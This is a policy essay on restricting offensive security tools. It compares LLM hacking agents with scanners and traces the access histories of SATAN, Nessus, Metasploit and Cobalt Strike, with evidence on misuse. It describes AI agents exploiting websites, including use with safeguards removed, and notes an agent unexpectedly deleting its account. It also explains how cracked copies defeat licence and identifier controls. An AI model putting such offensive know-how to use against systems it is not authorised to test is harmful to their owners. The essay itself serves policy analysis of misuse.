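The earlier agents depended on careful preparation by experts. Zhu and colleagues picked five or six documents for each specialist agent, and without these the success rate on single attempts fell by half. On Zero Energy, the models worked without human help. An attacker using such a model with its safeguards off would need much less knowledge than a Metasploit user.

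### Where scanners remain better

Scanners are cheaper than agents to run at scale. Testing 10,000 websites once would cost about $44,000 at the price per run that Zhu and colleagues paid, and about $740 at AWE's price. Scanning them with ZAP would use only machine time. Agents can still be cheaper than people. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $24 with their agents and $75 with a human expert. That difference will hardly matter to an attacker with one valuable target, but price does matter to someone who wants to try every site on a long list.

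A scanner with fixed checks is also more repeatable. A company can run the same scan every month and attribute most changes in the report to changes in its systems. The GPT-4 agents succeeded more than twice as often with five attempts as with one, so one failed attempt was weak evidence that a system was secure. This is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, who can try again. It may be shrinking, given that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

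Conventional tools still often do better than agents at broad coverage and well-understood flaws. Black Widow reached more forms and addresses than YuraScanner, and sqlmap succeeded where inputs an agent wrote itself had failed. None of these experiments tested the routine work Nessus does, such as checking thousands of machines for missing patches, but that work requires little improvisation, so there is little reason to pay for a language model to do it. Scanners also don't refuse requests, whereas one of the open models Zhu and colleagues tried refused 31% of the time.

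Scanners and agents can both cause unintended damage. A Burp Suite user can reduce the risk by leaving out the intrusive checks, but it is harder to anticipate that an agent will delete the account it is using.

It is unclear whether language-model agents or conventional scanners raise more false alarms, because most of these experiments counted successful exploits and ignored mistaken reports. The exception is YuraScanner's experiment, in which all 15 reports from the two tools were correct because their shared engine reports a flaw only when its test script runs in the browser. This suggests that false alarms depend more on how a tool confirms flaws than on whether it uses a language model. AWE also confirms its findings in a browser to avoid false alarms.

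Attackers can use both kinds of tool, since an agent can run ZAP or sqlmap when a fixed check is enough. Restricting the scanners would therefore limit agents too, but probably less each year if models can build their own replacements.

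## SATAN and Nessus: scanners released to the public

Attackers have had free scanners since at least 1993. Access to two of the best-known scanners changed in opposite directions. SATAN's developers held the tool (the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) back for six weeks in 1995 and then gave it to everyone. Nessus began as a free, open-source scanner, and its owner restricted it in stages from 2004.

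### SATAN's staged release

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, security specialists in California and the Netherlands, wrote SATAN for system administrators. Their release plan, which Dietz (1995), in *Satan-where to find it*, passed on to other administrators, had three stages:

- 24 February 1995: an early version for selected expert sites
- 15 March: a test version for selected major sites, and the documentation for the public
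- 5 April: the program for everyone

AI companies now release some of their most capable cyber models in a similar way, to selected organisations first. Farmer and Venema didn't explain the stages in their plan, but the stages gave defenders time to prepare. CERT (1995), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps victims of computer attacks, examined a test version and published a list of the holes SATAN looks for, with advice on closing them. A week before the release, the US Department of Energy's response team, CIAC, also published a guide, Fisher's *A Look at SATAN* (1995).

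The staged release did not keep the program away from attackers. In a message of 9 March that Dietz reproduces, Christopher Klaus, who had written a rival scanner, warned that the "computer underground" had had earlier versions for some time. Somebody had put an old copy on a public server, with the results of some scans of Sun Microsystems. Erickson (1995), in *Call Me Irresponsible*, reports that Kevin Mitnick, a notorious computer intruder, took another early copy when he broke into Farmer's system. Ram and Rand (1995), in *Satan*, point out that many download sites had the program on 4 April, before the final release date.

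Farmer and Venema also restricted what SATAN could do. At its lightest setting, it worked out what kind of machine it had found. The next setting identified the system and the services it offered, and the heaviest checked whether important access controls were missing or broken. They designed a fourth level that would break in, but never built it. For each hole, SATAN gave a short tutorial explaining the risk and the fix.

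The March documentation lists ten problems, such as download directories that any visitor could write to and password files that any machine could fetch. All were well known, and intruders had exploited them for years. Venema acknowledged that intruders had much more intrusive tools than SATAN. He and Farmer had such tools too, but did not want to give them "away to the world at large".

This second restriction held up better than the staged release, because a leaked copy of SATAN still couldn't break into anything. But users could add their own probes, and CERT expected that modified versions might include code to compromise systems.

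### The alarm, and Farmer's job

The press and some security officials reacted as if SATAN were a weapon. Erickson's editorial quotes Mike Higgins, the head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team, comparing the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". Donn Parker, a consultant at the research institute SRI, compared it to rocket launchers. The *Oakland Tribune* compared it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses", a line that O'Reilly later used to advertise its book *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998). Farmer himself expected "serious damage to some people", but thought that the release would make administrators more careful.

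CERT's warning was more measured, and it is still a good statement of the case against releasing such tools. The holes were not new, but an easy, widely available way to find them increased the threat to sites that had not closed them. SATAN also had an exploratory mode that could move from the machines the user had named to others, so even an honest user could end up scanning machines outside their own organisation.

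Farmer had recently joined the computer maker Silicon Graphics as its head of security. Erickson says the company fired him, but Farmer says in Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014) that a vice president and some lawyers gave him a choice shortly before the release. He could give SATAN only to the company's customers, work with the company to turn it into a product, not release it, or leave. He chose to leave. He also says he had told his boss about SATAN before he took the job.

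Two of those options would have turned SATAN into a restricted commercial tool. Silicon Graphics probably could not have enforced any of them, because Venema worked at a Dutch university, the main download site was in the Netherlands, and selected outsiders already had copies.

### What followed the release

Defenders responded quickly. CIAC wrote Courtney, a program that watches for SATAN's typical behaviour and reports the machine responsible. On the day of the release, CIAC's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) warned administrators about SATAN, offered them a copy, and told them where to get Courtney. The same day, Silicon Graphics published a customer advisory that went through SATAN's checks one by one. CIAC redistributed the advisory in May as *Protecting SGI IRIX Systems Against SATAN* (1995).

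SATAN 1.0 also had a flaw that could expose the machine running it. CERT's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) described the flaw, and Farmer and Venema fixed it in version 1.1.

Four days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, joked that the internet had survived the hordes. He doubted that many intruders would use SATAN, because it needed more memory than most home computers had and users had to install other software first. Four days was too short to show much, and Klaus was selling a competing product, but he was probably right that SATAN was inconvenient for beginners.

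CERT's July summary of recent attacks did not mention SATAN (CERT, 1995). The main incidents were forged network addresses (more than 170 reports in the preceding weeks), programs that capture passwords as they cross a network, and attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between machines. CERT had seen a large increase in NFS attacks, and programs to automate them had become widespread. Several of SATAN's checks concern NFS, so it may have helped some attackers find targets. But SATAN did not carry out the attacks, and intruders had other scanners.

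In CERT's incident records, the best available source of numbers, SATAN appears in 21 of 4,299 incidents between 1988 and 1995, and Klaus's scanner, ISS, appears in 93. The first SATAN incident dates from September 1994, more than six months before the public release, which fits the reports of leaked copies.

These counts are probably too low, because the records name a tool in only 778 incidents and victims often could not tell what had been used against them. The counts also cover less than nine months after SATAN's release, whereas ISS had been public for much longer. Still, if SATAN had caused anything like the predicted disaster, it should have appeared in the records more than 21 times.

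There is even less evidence on whether SATAN helped defenders. For *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, Farmer (1996) used SATAN and some simple extra tests to examine about 2,200 internet hosts in late 1996. Roughly 1,700 were prominent websites, such as those of banks, newspapers and US federal agencies, and the rest were chosen at random for comparison. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reported that 31% of the sites were highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. The prominent sites had serious potential flaws about twice as often as the random hosts.

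So after twenty months of free access to SATAN, many of these organisations still had not fixed well-known holes. Things might have been worse without it, but Farmer had no earlier survey to compare with, and many of the websites were probably new. He also scanned the sites without asking permission, partly because he expected few to reply, and nothing in SATAN prevented him from doing so.

Nobody seems to have measured whether break-ins rose or fell because of SATAN's release. The evidence is good enough to reject the most alarming predictions, but not to determine whether it did more good than harm.

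### A rival with stricter controls

Klaus first released ISS for free, then made it a commercial product. One reason he gave was that he wanted to add more dangerous checks without people abusing them. He also cited the chance to work on it full time and the fear of lawsuits. His main complaint about SATAN was that it was "control-free".

The commercial version was therefore limited in which networks and hosts it could scan. Klaus wrote that he had not heard of any intruders using version 2.1. Limits set by the supplier, as these seem to have been, are a much stronger control than a list of targets that users write themselves.

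But the free version of ISS was still available, and Klaus released an update to it the same month. CERT's count of 93 incidents isn't broken down by free and paid copies, but an intruder had little reason to buy a restricted scanner when an unrestricted one cost nothing. Klaus's clean record may be due as much to the free version as to his precautions.

### How Tenable closed Nessus

Nessus started as an open-source project under Renaud Deraison, who later co-founded Tenable. Its code was under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program as long as they pass on the same rights. By 2005, readers of a mailing list for users of Nmap, a free network mapper, had voted Nessus their favourite security tool.

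The restrictions came in three steps. The first is from an interview with Tenable's founders in NewsForge's *Nessus 3.0 to abandon GPL licensing*, and the other two are from *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects* by Fyodor (2005), the developer of Nmap.

| Date | What Tenable restricted | What remained free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | New checks, which paying customers received seven days before everyone else | The scanner's code, and each check after a week |
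| February 2005 | Consulting work, for which users had to fax Tenable a request for permission | Other uses, with delayed checks |
| October 2005 (announced) | The code of Nessus 3, which users could run but not redistribute | Nessus 3 itself, with delayed checks, and the code of Nessus 2 |

The first step was possible because Tenable could license its plugins, which contained the checks, separately from the scanner, which was still open source. Ron Gula, the other Tenable founder at the interview, compared this to the web server Apache. Anyone can download Apache, but that doesn't give them the right to copy the content of Apache's home page.

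The faxed form applied to consultants who were earning money with Nessus, not to people who scanned strangers for their own purposes. An attacker would not have sent it, so the form was not an early example of buyer screening.

Deraison said the company closed the code because open source had not worked for Nessus. Almost nobody outside the company had improved the scanning engine in six years, he said, and some organisations could not use Nessus because their rules barred open-source software. Gula wanted more users, especially on Windows and in large companies. He also said some of the world's largest security providers bought the current checks and used them to serve governments and universities.

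The critics accepted little of this. One user wrote on the Nessus mailing list that volunteers had concentrated on plugins because they thought this was more useful, and might have worked on the engine if they had known Tenable would close its source code. The user also accused Tenable of refusing free plugins when it planned to sell its own. George Theall, a Tenable employee who had written dozens of plugins as a volunteer, replied that he could remember only one or two rejections, in each case because another volunteer had submitted the same check first.

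Tenable later answered in *A new direction for open source* that it had gained far more users than before, most of them on Windows, and still maintained Nessus 2 free of charge.

Tenable was trying to get Nessus onto more computers, and it did not say that the tool had become too dangerous to give away. Its critics did not complain that the new terms would fail to stop criminals, either. Because Tenable didn't design the licence to stop criminals, the licence is weak evidence about how well restrictions prevent misuse. If criminals went on using Nessus, that would not show that such restrictions fail.

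### What a seven-day delay does

The delay still matters here because a supplier could impose the same one for security reasons. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and Tenable has a check for it the next day. A paying customer can scan its whole network that day, but a defender who doesn't pay has to wait until the eighth day. Until then, the defender can read the announcement and install the patch, but has to find the affected machines some other way and can't use Nessus to confirm that it hasn't missed any.

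The effect of the seven-day delay depends on how often the defender scans. Someone who scans every day runs each new check a week late. For someone who scans every 30 days, a new check will miss the next scan about 23% of the time (7 days out of 30) and go unused for another month. The rest of the time the delay makes no difference. The average loss is a week in both cases, but the monthly user is affected less often and for much longer each time.

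Attackers have more ways around the delay:

- They can buy the current feed, if the supplier sells it to anyone who pays.
- A skilled attacker can write a check from the public announcement, or skip the check and try the exploit on every machine.
- Anyone can wait a week and scan for the machines that are still unpatched.

The delay hinders unskilled attackers who rely on the free feed, but it protects only machines whose owners install the patch during that week. A machine still unpatched on the eighth day is as easy to find as it would have been on the first without the delay. Defenders who rely on the free feed are also less likely to patch in time, because they don't get the check either.

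A delay like this probably hurts defenders with little money more than it hurts attackers, although neither Tenable nor its critics seem to have measured the effect. It would make more sense to give all legitimate defenders the checks immediately and delay them only for everyone else. But the supplier would then have to identify the legitimate defenders, and payment does not show who they are.

### Copies that Tenable could not withdraw

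The GPL gave users permanent rights to the versions they already had. NewsForge noted that users who disliked the new licence could maintain and extend those releases. Deraison promised bug fixes for Nessus 2 and expected the great majority of plugins to work on both versions.

An attacker who stayed with Nessus 2 would mainly have missed out on faster scans. Deraison reported that Nessus 3 was on average twice as fast on a local network, and up to five times as fast on Windows desktops. The extra speed would help a company with thousands of machines to scan, but doing without it would hardly stop a criminal.

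Volunteers began work on alternatives almost immediately. Less than two weeks after the announcement, *GPL Nessus Forks* (Fendley, 2005) listed four free projects: GNessUs, Porz-Wahn, Segusius and GPL Nessus Checks. Some were forks, which developers built separately from the last open version. A reader later added that the early projects had soon stopped and that OpenVAS was the one that continued as a replacement for Nessus. OpenVAS probably grew out of GNessUs, which Fendley had expected to be renamed.

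The failed projects show that having the right to a scanner's code isn't enough to keep the scanner useful. Someone has to write checks for new flaws every week, and Tenable paid people to do that. Tenable permanently lost control of the old code but kept control of its new checks, which were worth more each year.

Open-weight models are like Nessus 2 in that their developers can't recall them, but they should take longer to become obsolete. An old scanner needs a new plugin for each new flaw, whereas a language-model agent can work from a published description, as the GPT-4 agent of 2024 did. Old copies of Nessus became less useful without updates mostly because they depended on plugins, so a supplier has less reason to expect that a released model will soon become useless in the same way.

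### Licence terms since then

Tenable's terms later became more explicit about misuse. Version 13 of the Nessus licence, issued in March 2015, allows users to scan only their own networks or those they have authority to scan. Consultants need the required consents from their clients, but the terms do not mention a faxed request to Tenable.

Most of the other restrictions protect Tenable's business. The free edition, Nessus Home, is for individuals who scan personal systems for non-commercial purposes, so companies and government bodies have to pay. Employees of Tenable's competitors may not use Nessus at all. Users may write plugins with Tenable's libraries but may not publish those plugins.

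The clause on Nessus Home mentions no delay in new checks. It now separates free users from paying ones by what they may do rather than by when they get the checks. This is better for honest home users, but also for attackers, who can get the free edition by agreeing to terms they intend to break. Tenable asks for no personal details beyond a name, a phone number and an email address, which is far less than it would need to screen buyers.

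The licence gives Tenable an unusual right to collect the results of scans by Nessus Home users. Those results could in principle reveal that somebody was scanning a company's network with a home licence. But the stated purpose of collecting them is to improve the software, and the terms describe no check on whether the user has permission to scan a particular target.

In 2026 Tenable still offers a free edition, now called Nessus Essentials, and sells subscriptions to more capable ones. It can cut off updates to customers who stop paying, but it still relies on users to keep their promise to scan only authorised networks.

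## Metasploit: a free framework and screened commercial editions

Nessus became more closed, whereas Metasploit's developers adopted a restrictive licence for version 3.0 but dropped it in 2008. Since then anyone has been free to use, change or sell the framework. Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and built other editions on it, and in 2015 it began screening people abroad who asked for those editions. For several years people could get much the same exploits with or without being screened, so Metasploit is a useful case for judging what buyer screening achieves.

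### From loose scripts to a framework

In 2003 HD Moore worked for a small security company whose penetration testers relied on a large, messy collection of exploits. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that typical public exploits were useless for professional work. Many contained fixed memory addresses, and they lacked the information a tester needed to adapt them to another target.

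The first version of Metasploit came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. The second followed in April 2004 with 19, all of which Moore and a second developer had rewritten from scratch. Some people dismissed Metasploit as a toy for "script kiddies", attackers who run other people's code without understanding it.

Attackers could get exploit code for free before Metasploit. The framework made that code more reliable and put it in a common format, which saved work for both professional testers and unskilled attackers.

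### Three licences in five years

Versions 1 and 2 were available under both the GPL and the Perl Artistic License, which allow others to reuse the code. Once version 2 had about 50,000 users, companies began to take advantage of this. In Rapid7's *Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing*, Moore describes one that sold laptops with Metasploit installed, purely to demonstrate that its own product could detect the attacks. Another sold a tool with nearly the same list of exploits as Metasploit and bought search ads on Metasploit's name. Both companies had complied with the licence, but they hadn't contributed any bug fixes.

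The three core developers responded by setting up a company to hold their copyrights and hiring a lawyer. The legal work and filing fees came to about $3,000. Moore (2006), in *Framework License*, set out five goals for the new terms:

- Metasploit should stay free to use and distribute, with its source code open.
- People who wrote modules could choose their own licences for them.
- Nobody could sell the framework or bundle it with a commercial product.
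- Everyone should get the benefit of other people's patches.
- Contributors should have legal protection.

According to InternetNews' *Open Source Metasploit Improves Evasion*, Moore told an audience that he didn't want Metasploit to end up like Nessus, which had closed its source the year before. He didn't expect to make money from open source and wanted to make sure nobody else made any either.

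The licence addressed criminal use only in a general clause that required users to obey the law. One user asked whether he could alter exploits so that intrusion-detection systems would be less likely to notice them. "Of course," Moore replied, provided that he didn't release a modified version in breach of the licence. The rules were much stricter about publishing a modified copy than about using one. Version 1.1 also limited part of the licence to personal and non-commercial use, which was awkward for honest professionals. Moore removed those words in December 2006 so that people could use Metasploit in paid penetration tests, as he explained in *Legal question (Metasploit Framework License v1.1)*.

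By early 2008 the other two core developers had left, and Moore needed new ones. Contributors had little reason to commit to code they might lose access to if the licence changed again. Moore therefore released version 3.2 in October 2008 under the BSD licence, which permits almost any reuse, including in commercial products. He expected companies to abuse this, but thought the project was strong enough to compete with companies using its code as long as it wrote new code faster than they did.

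Like Tenable's terms for Nessus, Moore's licences dealt with business rather than crime. The 3.0 licence apparently did stop companies from copying the project, but companies that sell products can be identified and have something to lose in court. A licence is harder to enforce against people who break into computer systems, because they usually hide their names, locations and assets.

### What Rapid7 bought, and what it sold

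Rapid7, which already made the vulnerability scanner NeXpose, announced in October 2009 that it had acquired Metasploit's domains, trademarks and copyrights. Dark Reading's *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* reported that five people would initially work on the open-source project. Moore worried most about keeping the code free, but he found this the easy part of the negotiations. The open model had kept the project going for six years, and Rapid7 had no interest in ending that model.

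Rapid7 made its money from paid editions instead. It also released a free Community edition in 2011, which, according to SecurityWeek's *Rapid7 Launches Community Edition of Metasploit Pro*, combined the framework with an easier interface and some basic features from the paid version. The main editions compare as follows:

| Edition | Price | Screening abroad from April 2015 | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
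| Framework | Free | None | Available |
| Community | Free, with a one-year licence | Yes | Discontinued in July 2019 |
| Pro | Paid, with a 14-day free trial | Yes | Available |

### The screen of April 2015

From 19 April 2015, people outside the United States and Canada had to request a licence for Metasploit Pro or Community and give Rapid7 information about themselves or their organisation. Reviews could take up to 48 hours. Rapid7 said in *Availability of Metasploit Community & Metasploit Pro Trials Outside US & Canada* that most private applicants would get a licence. It would mainly refuse foreign government agencies, unless the US Department of Commerce approved. Existing licences remained valid until they expired. Rapid7 attributed the change to export rules on encryption and growing regulation of intrusion software.

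In a later post, Rapid7 told applicants that its legal team checked every request by hand. Applicants had to supply a street address, in Latin letters without accents, because Rapid7 could not validate anything else. Some people had filled in the form with rows of dashes or random letters. Rapid7 also rejected government agencies that had not identified themselves as such, so the screening caught at least some omissions.

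However, neither post mentions asking applicants what they wanted to test or whether they had permission. A criminal in Paris with a plausible street address would probably have passed, while a French ministry that wanted to test its own network would have needed a US export licence. That is reasonable for an export rule aimed at governments but would be strange for a rule against break-ins.

The current terms are similar. Rapid7's *Notice of U.S. Export Controls for Restricted Products* bars unlicensed transfers of Metasploit Pro and Community to government users outside the US and Canada. It also bars unlicensed transfers of any Rapid7 product to embargoed places (Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) and to people on US government lists of prohibited persons. The restricted uses it lists are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and certain nuclear technology. It does not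 mention unauthorised access to computers. The notice still covers the Community edition, which Rapid7 discontinued more than seven years ago.

### Screening an edition when another is free

When Rapid7 announced the screen, it said the Framework would remain available abroad "without additional process". Anyone Rapid7 refused could therefore download the Framework the same day.

Applicants who were refused Pro went without its automation, simpler workflows, reports, team features and technical support. An attacker has little use for a polished report, but automation and an easy interface would help a beginner. Screening could keep these extras from the people it turned away and keep Rapid7 compliant with US law, but it couldn't keep the exploits from anybody.

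Even the extra convenience of the Community edition mattered less over time. Rapid7 explained in *End of Sale Announced for Metasploit Community* (2019) that in 2011 the edition had been one of the few ways to get Metasploit in a ready-made installer. By 2019 the Framework came packaged with Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers, and Rapid7 offered its own free installer. The unscreened Framework had made the screened free edition more or less redundant within about four years.

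A plain-English attack agent could narrow the remaining gap between the free Framework and Pro. If a language model can choose and run the Framework's modules, it supplies some of the automation that people would otherwise need Pro for. A supplier that screens users of its best edition therefore has to keep reassessing what the free edition can do once somebody connects it to a capable model.

### The dispute over releasing offensive tools

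Security professionals have long argued over whether to release offensive tools to everyone, as Rapid7 does with Metasploit's free edition, and the argument intensified again in 2019. Andrew Thompson, who worked for the security company FireEye, accepted that offensive tools serve security but argued that there was no good justification for releasing them to everyone on the internet. According to daniel-infosec's *Adding to the Dialogue*, Thompson supported this with FireEye's data on real breaches. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) lists arguments on both sides, including that free public tools are deniable and almost disposable, so an attacker loses little when a defender discovers one.

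The security researcher Amit Serper took the other side. In a post reproduced in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, he argued that if state-backed groups didn't use PowerShell Empire, a well-known public attack tool, they would write something unknown instead. Defenders can at least study a public tool. Scriptjunkie adds that free tools let people without money learn the trade and prove their skills, and help organisations check whether a weakness is real. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply to Thompson, complains that he offered few real solutions.

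Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers could replace the tools. Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* distinguishes unsophisticated attackers, who use open tools because they can't develop their own, from advanced ones, who use them to free resources for other work. Serper's argument is quite strong for the advanced groups but weak for the unsophisticated ones, who would not produce a secret replacement for PowerShell Empire if it disappeared.

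Free tools seem useful even to the advanced groups. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* notes that Mimikatz, a free tool for extracting passwords from Windows, became a staple of state-backed intrusions almost immediately after its release. Those groups could presumably have written an equivalent, but it would have taken them time.

Honest testers who can't get a restricted tool legally will usually do without it, while a criminal may be able to get a stolen copy. Restriction can still be useful, but it hinders some defenders even when it works.

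### Whether public exploit code raises attacks

Researchers have measured parts of this, though none of the studies below isolates Metasploit. The most careful evidence is about announcing flaws rather than publishing code that exploits them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that discoverers announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported privately.

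Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets. The effect was larger when many other vulnerabilities were coming out, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. But the total number of attacks was about the same, since they also ended sooner. In a summary for the LSE, Mitra and Ransbotham infer that disclosure speeds up countermeasures as well. This is plausible, although attackers may also have moved on because they ran out of easy targets.

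Keeping exploit code private doesn't keep a flaw secret. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues that found a short-run rise in attacks after disclosure and also after the release of a patch. Attackers can learn a good deal about a flaw by looking at what the patch changes.

The largest dataset on exploit code is in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021), which used data from nearly 500 organisations and covered almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published since 2017. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of them, 3.7% had recorded attacks, and 1.3% had both. By these figures, attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code had about 15 times as much attack activity as those without.

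Exploit writers and attackers both favor flaws that are easy to attack and sit in popular software, so this gap should not be read as the effect of publishing. When Cyentia compared only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the gap grew to nearly 30 times. That comparison is fairer, but it still doesn't account for how popular the software was or how easy each flaw was to exploit.

An earlier report in the series, also called *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks rose five-fold when exploit code came out. This before-and-after comparison is more persuasive, but half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's publication, so news of the flaw may account for part of the rise.

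Cyentia's most useful finding is that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before a patch than when the patch came first. Defenders were also slower, taking 112 days rather than 97 to fix half of the affected systems, and detection signatures arrived later. Cyentia concluded that publishing exploit code before a patch harms defenders. It tested only two other explanations for the earlier attacks, faster fixing and faster detection, but claimed to have ruled out every other explanation. It did not test whether people rush to publish exploits for flaws that were already attractive targets. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, supplied the data and paid for the report.

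Even so, the case against publishing an exploit before a patch looks fairly strong. The effect of releasing a Metasploit module after the patch is less clear. In Cyentia's data, defenders stayed ahead of attackers most of the time in those cases, but many systems remained unpatched for months. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues in which the median public exploit appeared after only two days, though a minority came out much later and raised the mean to 91 days. A two-day wait, like Tenable's seven-day delay, helps only defenders who patch quickly.

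Defenders can also use public exploit code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a method for turning it into rules that search a company's logs for signs of an attack. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, Python exploit code was public a median of 22 days before anyone published such a rule. Defenders could write their own rules during that gap, when attackers already have the code and most defenders have no rule.

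Attackers also often exploit vulnerabilities that have no public exploit, so ending publication altogether would still leave them many to use. Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* counted 161 vulnerabilities exploited in the first half of 2025, and only 42% had a public exploit.

### Metasploit on attackers' servers

According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 command-and-control servers in 2020. Intruders use these servers to send orders to compromised computers. Metasploit ran on 1,122 of these servers, or roughly 11%, and Cobalt Strike ran on 1,441.

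Metasploit was still in second place five years later. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes more than 10% of the servers that ran offensive security tools to Metasploit and about half to Cobalt Strike. Metasploit's share can't be compared with its 2020 figure, because the 2020 total included ordinary malware, but its ranking suggests that it has long been a standard tool.

It is unclear how many of these servers belong to criminals. Recorded Future believes that most of the tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users, so some of the servers must belong to authorised testers. Its victim data also differ from its server data. Metasploit is not among the leading tools in any of the five countries with the most victims, where Cobalt Strike, Sliver and Mythic appear repeatedly.

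Whoever runs the Metasploit servers didn't need a licence key from Rapid7, since the free Framework is enough. But being free can't be the only thing that attracts attackers, because Cobalt Strike ranked first in both years, and its makers sold it only to vetted buyers.

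## Cobalt Strike: vetted buyers and cracked copies

Tenable restricted Nessus for business reasons, and Rapid7 screened Metasploit's users to comply with export rules. US export rules cover Cobalt Strike too, but Fortra also wants to keep it away from criminals. Fortra designs Cobalt Strike to closely imitate advanced malware, and says it limits distribution to security professionals who will use the tool ethically.

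The controls on Cobalt Strike are much stricter than Tenable's or Rapid7's. Criminals have still used it for more than a decade, largely through "cracked" copies altered to run without a valid licence.

### Controls on buyers and copies

Strategic Cyber, the original maker, screened customers before Fortra bought the product in 2020. The table lists Fortra's main controls, and its second and third columns are partly inference.

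| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment of every trial request and order | Impostors, and buyers with no plausible use for the tool | A good cover story, or a genuine customer who later misuses the tool |
| Checks of foreign applicants against US lists of prohibited parties | Sanctioned people and groups who apply under their own names | Criminals who are not on a list, and front companies |
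| Downloads for approved applicants only | Strangers who try to get the program from Fortra | Copies from anyone else |
| Weakened trial version, which is worse at evading defences | Attackers who get a trial and want to use it on a real target | Attackers with the full version |
| Licence file, without which the program won't start | Use after a licence expires | Copies from which somebody has removed the check |
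| Customer identifier in generated files | Customers who would leak or misuse a copy if nobody could trace it | Copies in which somebody has changed the number |

Some customers must also sign a statement about what they may use the product for, and Fortra reports every foreign sale and trial to the US government.

The risk assessment is the most demanding of these controls because it covers the buyer's purpose as well as their identity. In an example given by Strategic Cyber, a detective in a small-town police department asked for a trial, using an address on the department's own domain. The company did not doubt the department's identity or location, but it couldn't see why such a small force would need Cobalt Strike, so it refused. A few days later it got an oddly written reply from a sender called "Minolta Copier", whose address contained the model number of an office printer. The company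 rang the police to say that somebody had probably hacked the printer.

A list of prohibited parties would not have caught this applicant, nor would Rapid7's check of street addresses. Strategic Cyber acknowledged that its screening reduced the risk without eliminating it. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it refused or how many approved buyers later misused the tool.

### What Fortra can see after a sale

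Customers run Cobalt Strike on their own machines. According to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, the program does not "phone home" beyond the update process, so Fortra can't see what a customer attacks or switch off a copy remotely. A customer can update the program on one computer and carry it to a network with no internet connection. Because security testers handle their clients' secrets, many would presumably refuse a tool that reported back to its maker.

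Cobalt Strike also limits use through its licence file, which it checks at startup and once a day. If the licence runs out during an operation, the server that controls the compromised machines keeps running for 14 days and then shuts down. A file for version 4.8 or earlier also works with older versions. Since version 4.9, each file has worked with only one release, so a stolen file can't be used to start the next version.

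Since version 3.9, Cobalt Strike has put a four-byte number, the customer identifier, in the files it generates for compromised machines. The number isn't in the network traffic, so investigators need one of these files to read it. If the number is genuine, Fortra should be able to work out whose licence produced the file. Trial copies all carry the number zero.

The number in a cracked copy often doesn't identify anyone. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) found some numbers, such as 987654321, on more than 100 machines each, often because of cracking or deliberate tampering. A false number can still help investigators link attacks if one criminal keeps using it. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* (2026) used such numbers as part of its evidence in following a ransomware attacker through four gangs.

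### How cracked copies became common

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) says pirated copies became popular in the mid-2010s, a few years after Cobalt Strike's launch. Criminals downloaded them from illegal marketplaces and the dark web. The legal version comes with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use a pirated one.

Few criminals had to steal Cobalt Strike themselves, because one stolen copy can be passed to any number of users. According to Bitdefender, Europol, the EU's police agency, describes thefts of older versions as rare. Recorded Future lists the leak of the source code long ago among the reasons for the program's popularity, along with its ease of use and flexibility.

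In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's health service and, by Microsoft's account, took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families that relied on cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. That figure covers the families' attacks in general, so some may not have involved Cobalt Strike. Microsoft also saw attackers working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

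Brute Ratel, a commercial attack tool similar to Cobalt Strike, also leaked. It came out in 2020, and Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) reports that a cracked version was on underground forums by 2022.

### The court order and the police operation

Fortra could not recall the cracked copies, so it tried to make them harder to use. On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share threat information, to disrupt the servers and domains the copies used. The three announced the action in April.

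The court order allowed the partners to notify the companies hosting the attackers' command-and-control servers, and the national response teams that help take such servers offline. The partners also seized domains and redirected the traffic to machines they controlled, which cut the attackers off from their victims.

The case relied partly on copyright claims by both Fortra and Microsoft, because the criminals had altered Fortra's code and abused Microsoft's. A copyright claim is presumably easier to prove than a break-in, because the owner only has to show that somebody is using its code without permission. Microsoft predicted that the criminals would try to recover, and did not expect a permanent victory.

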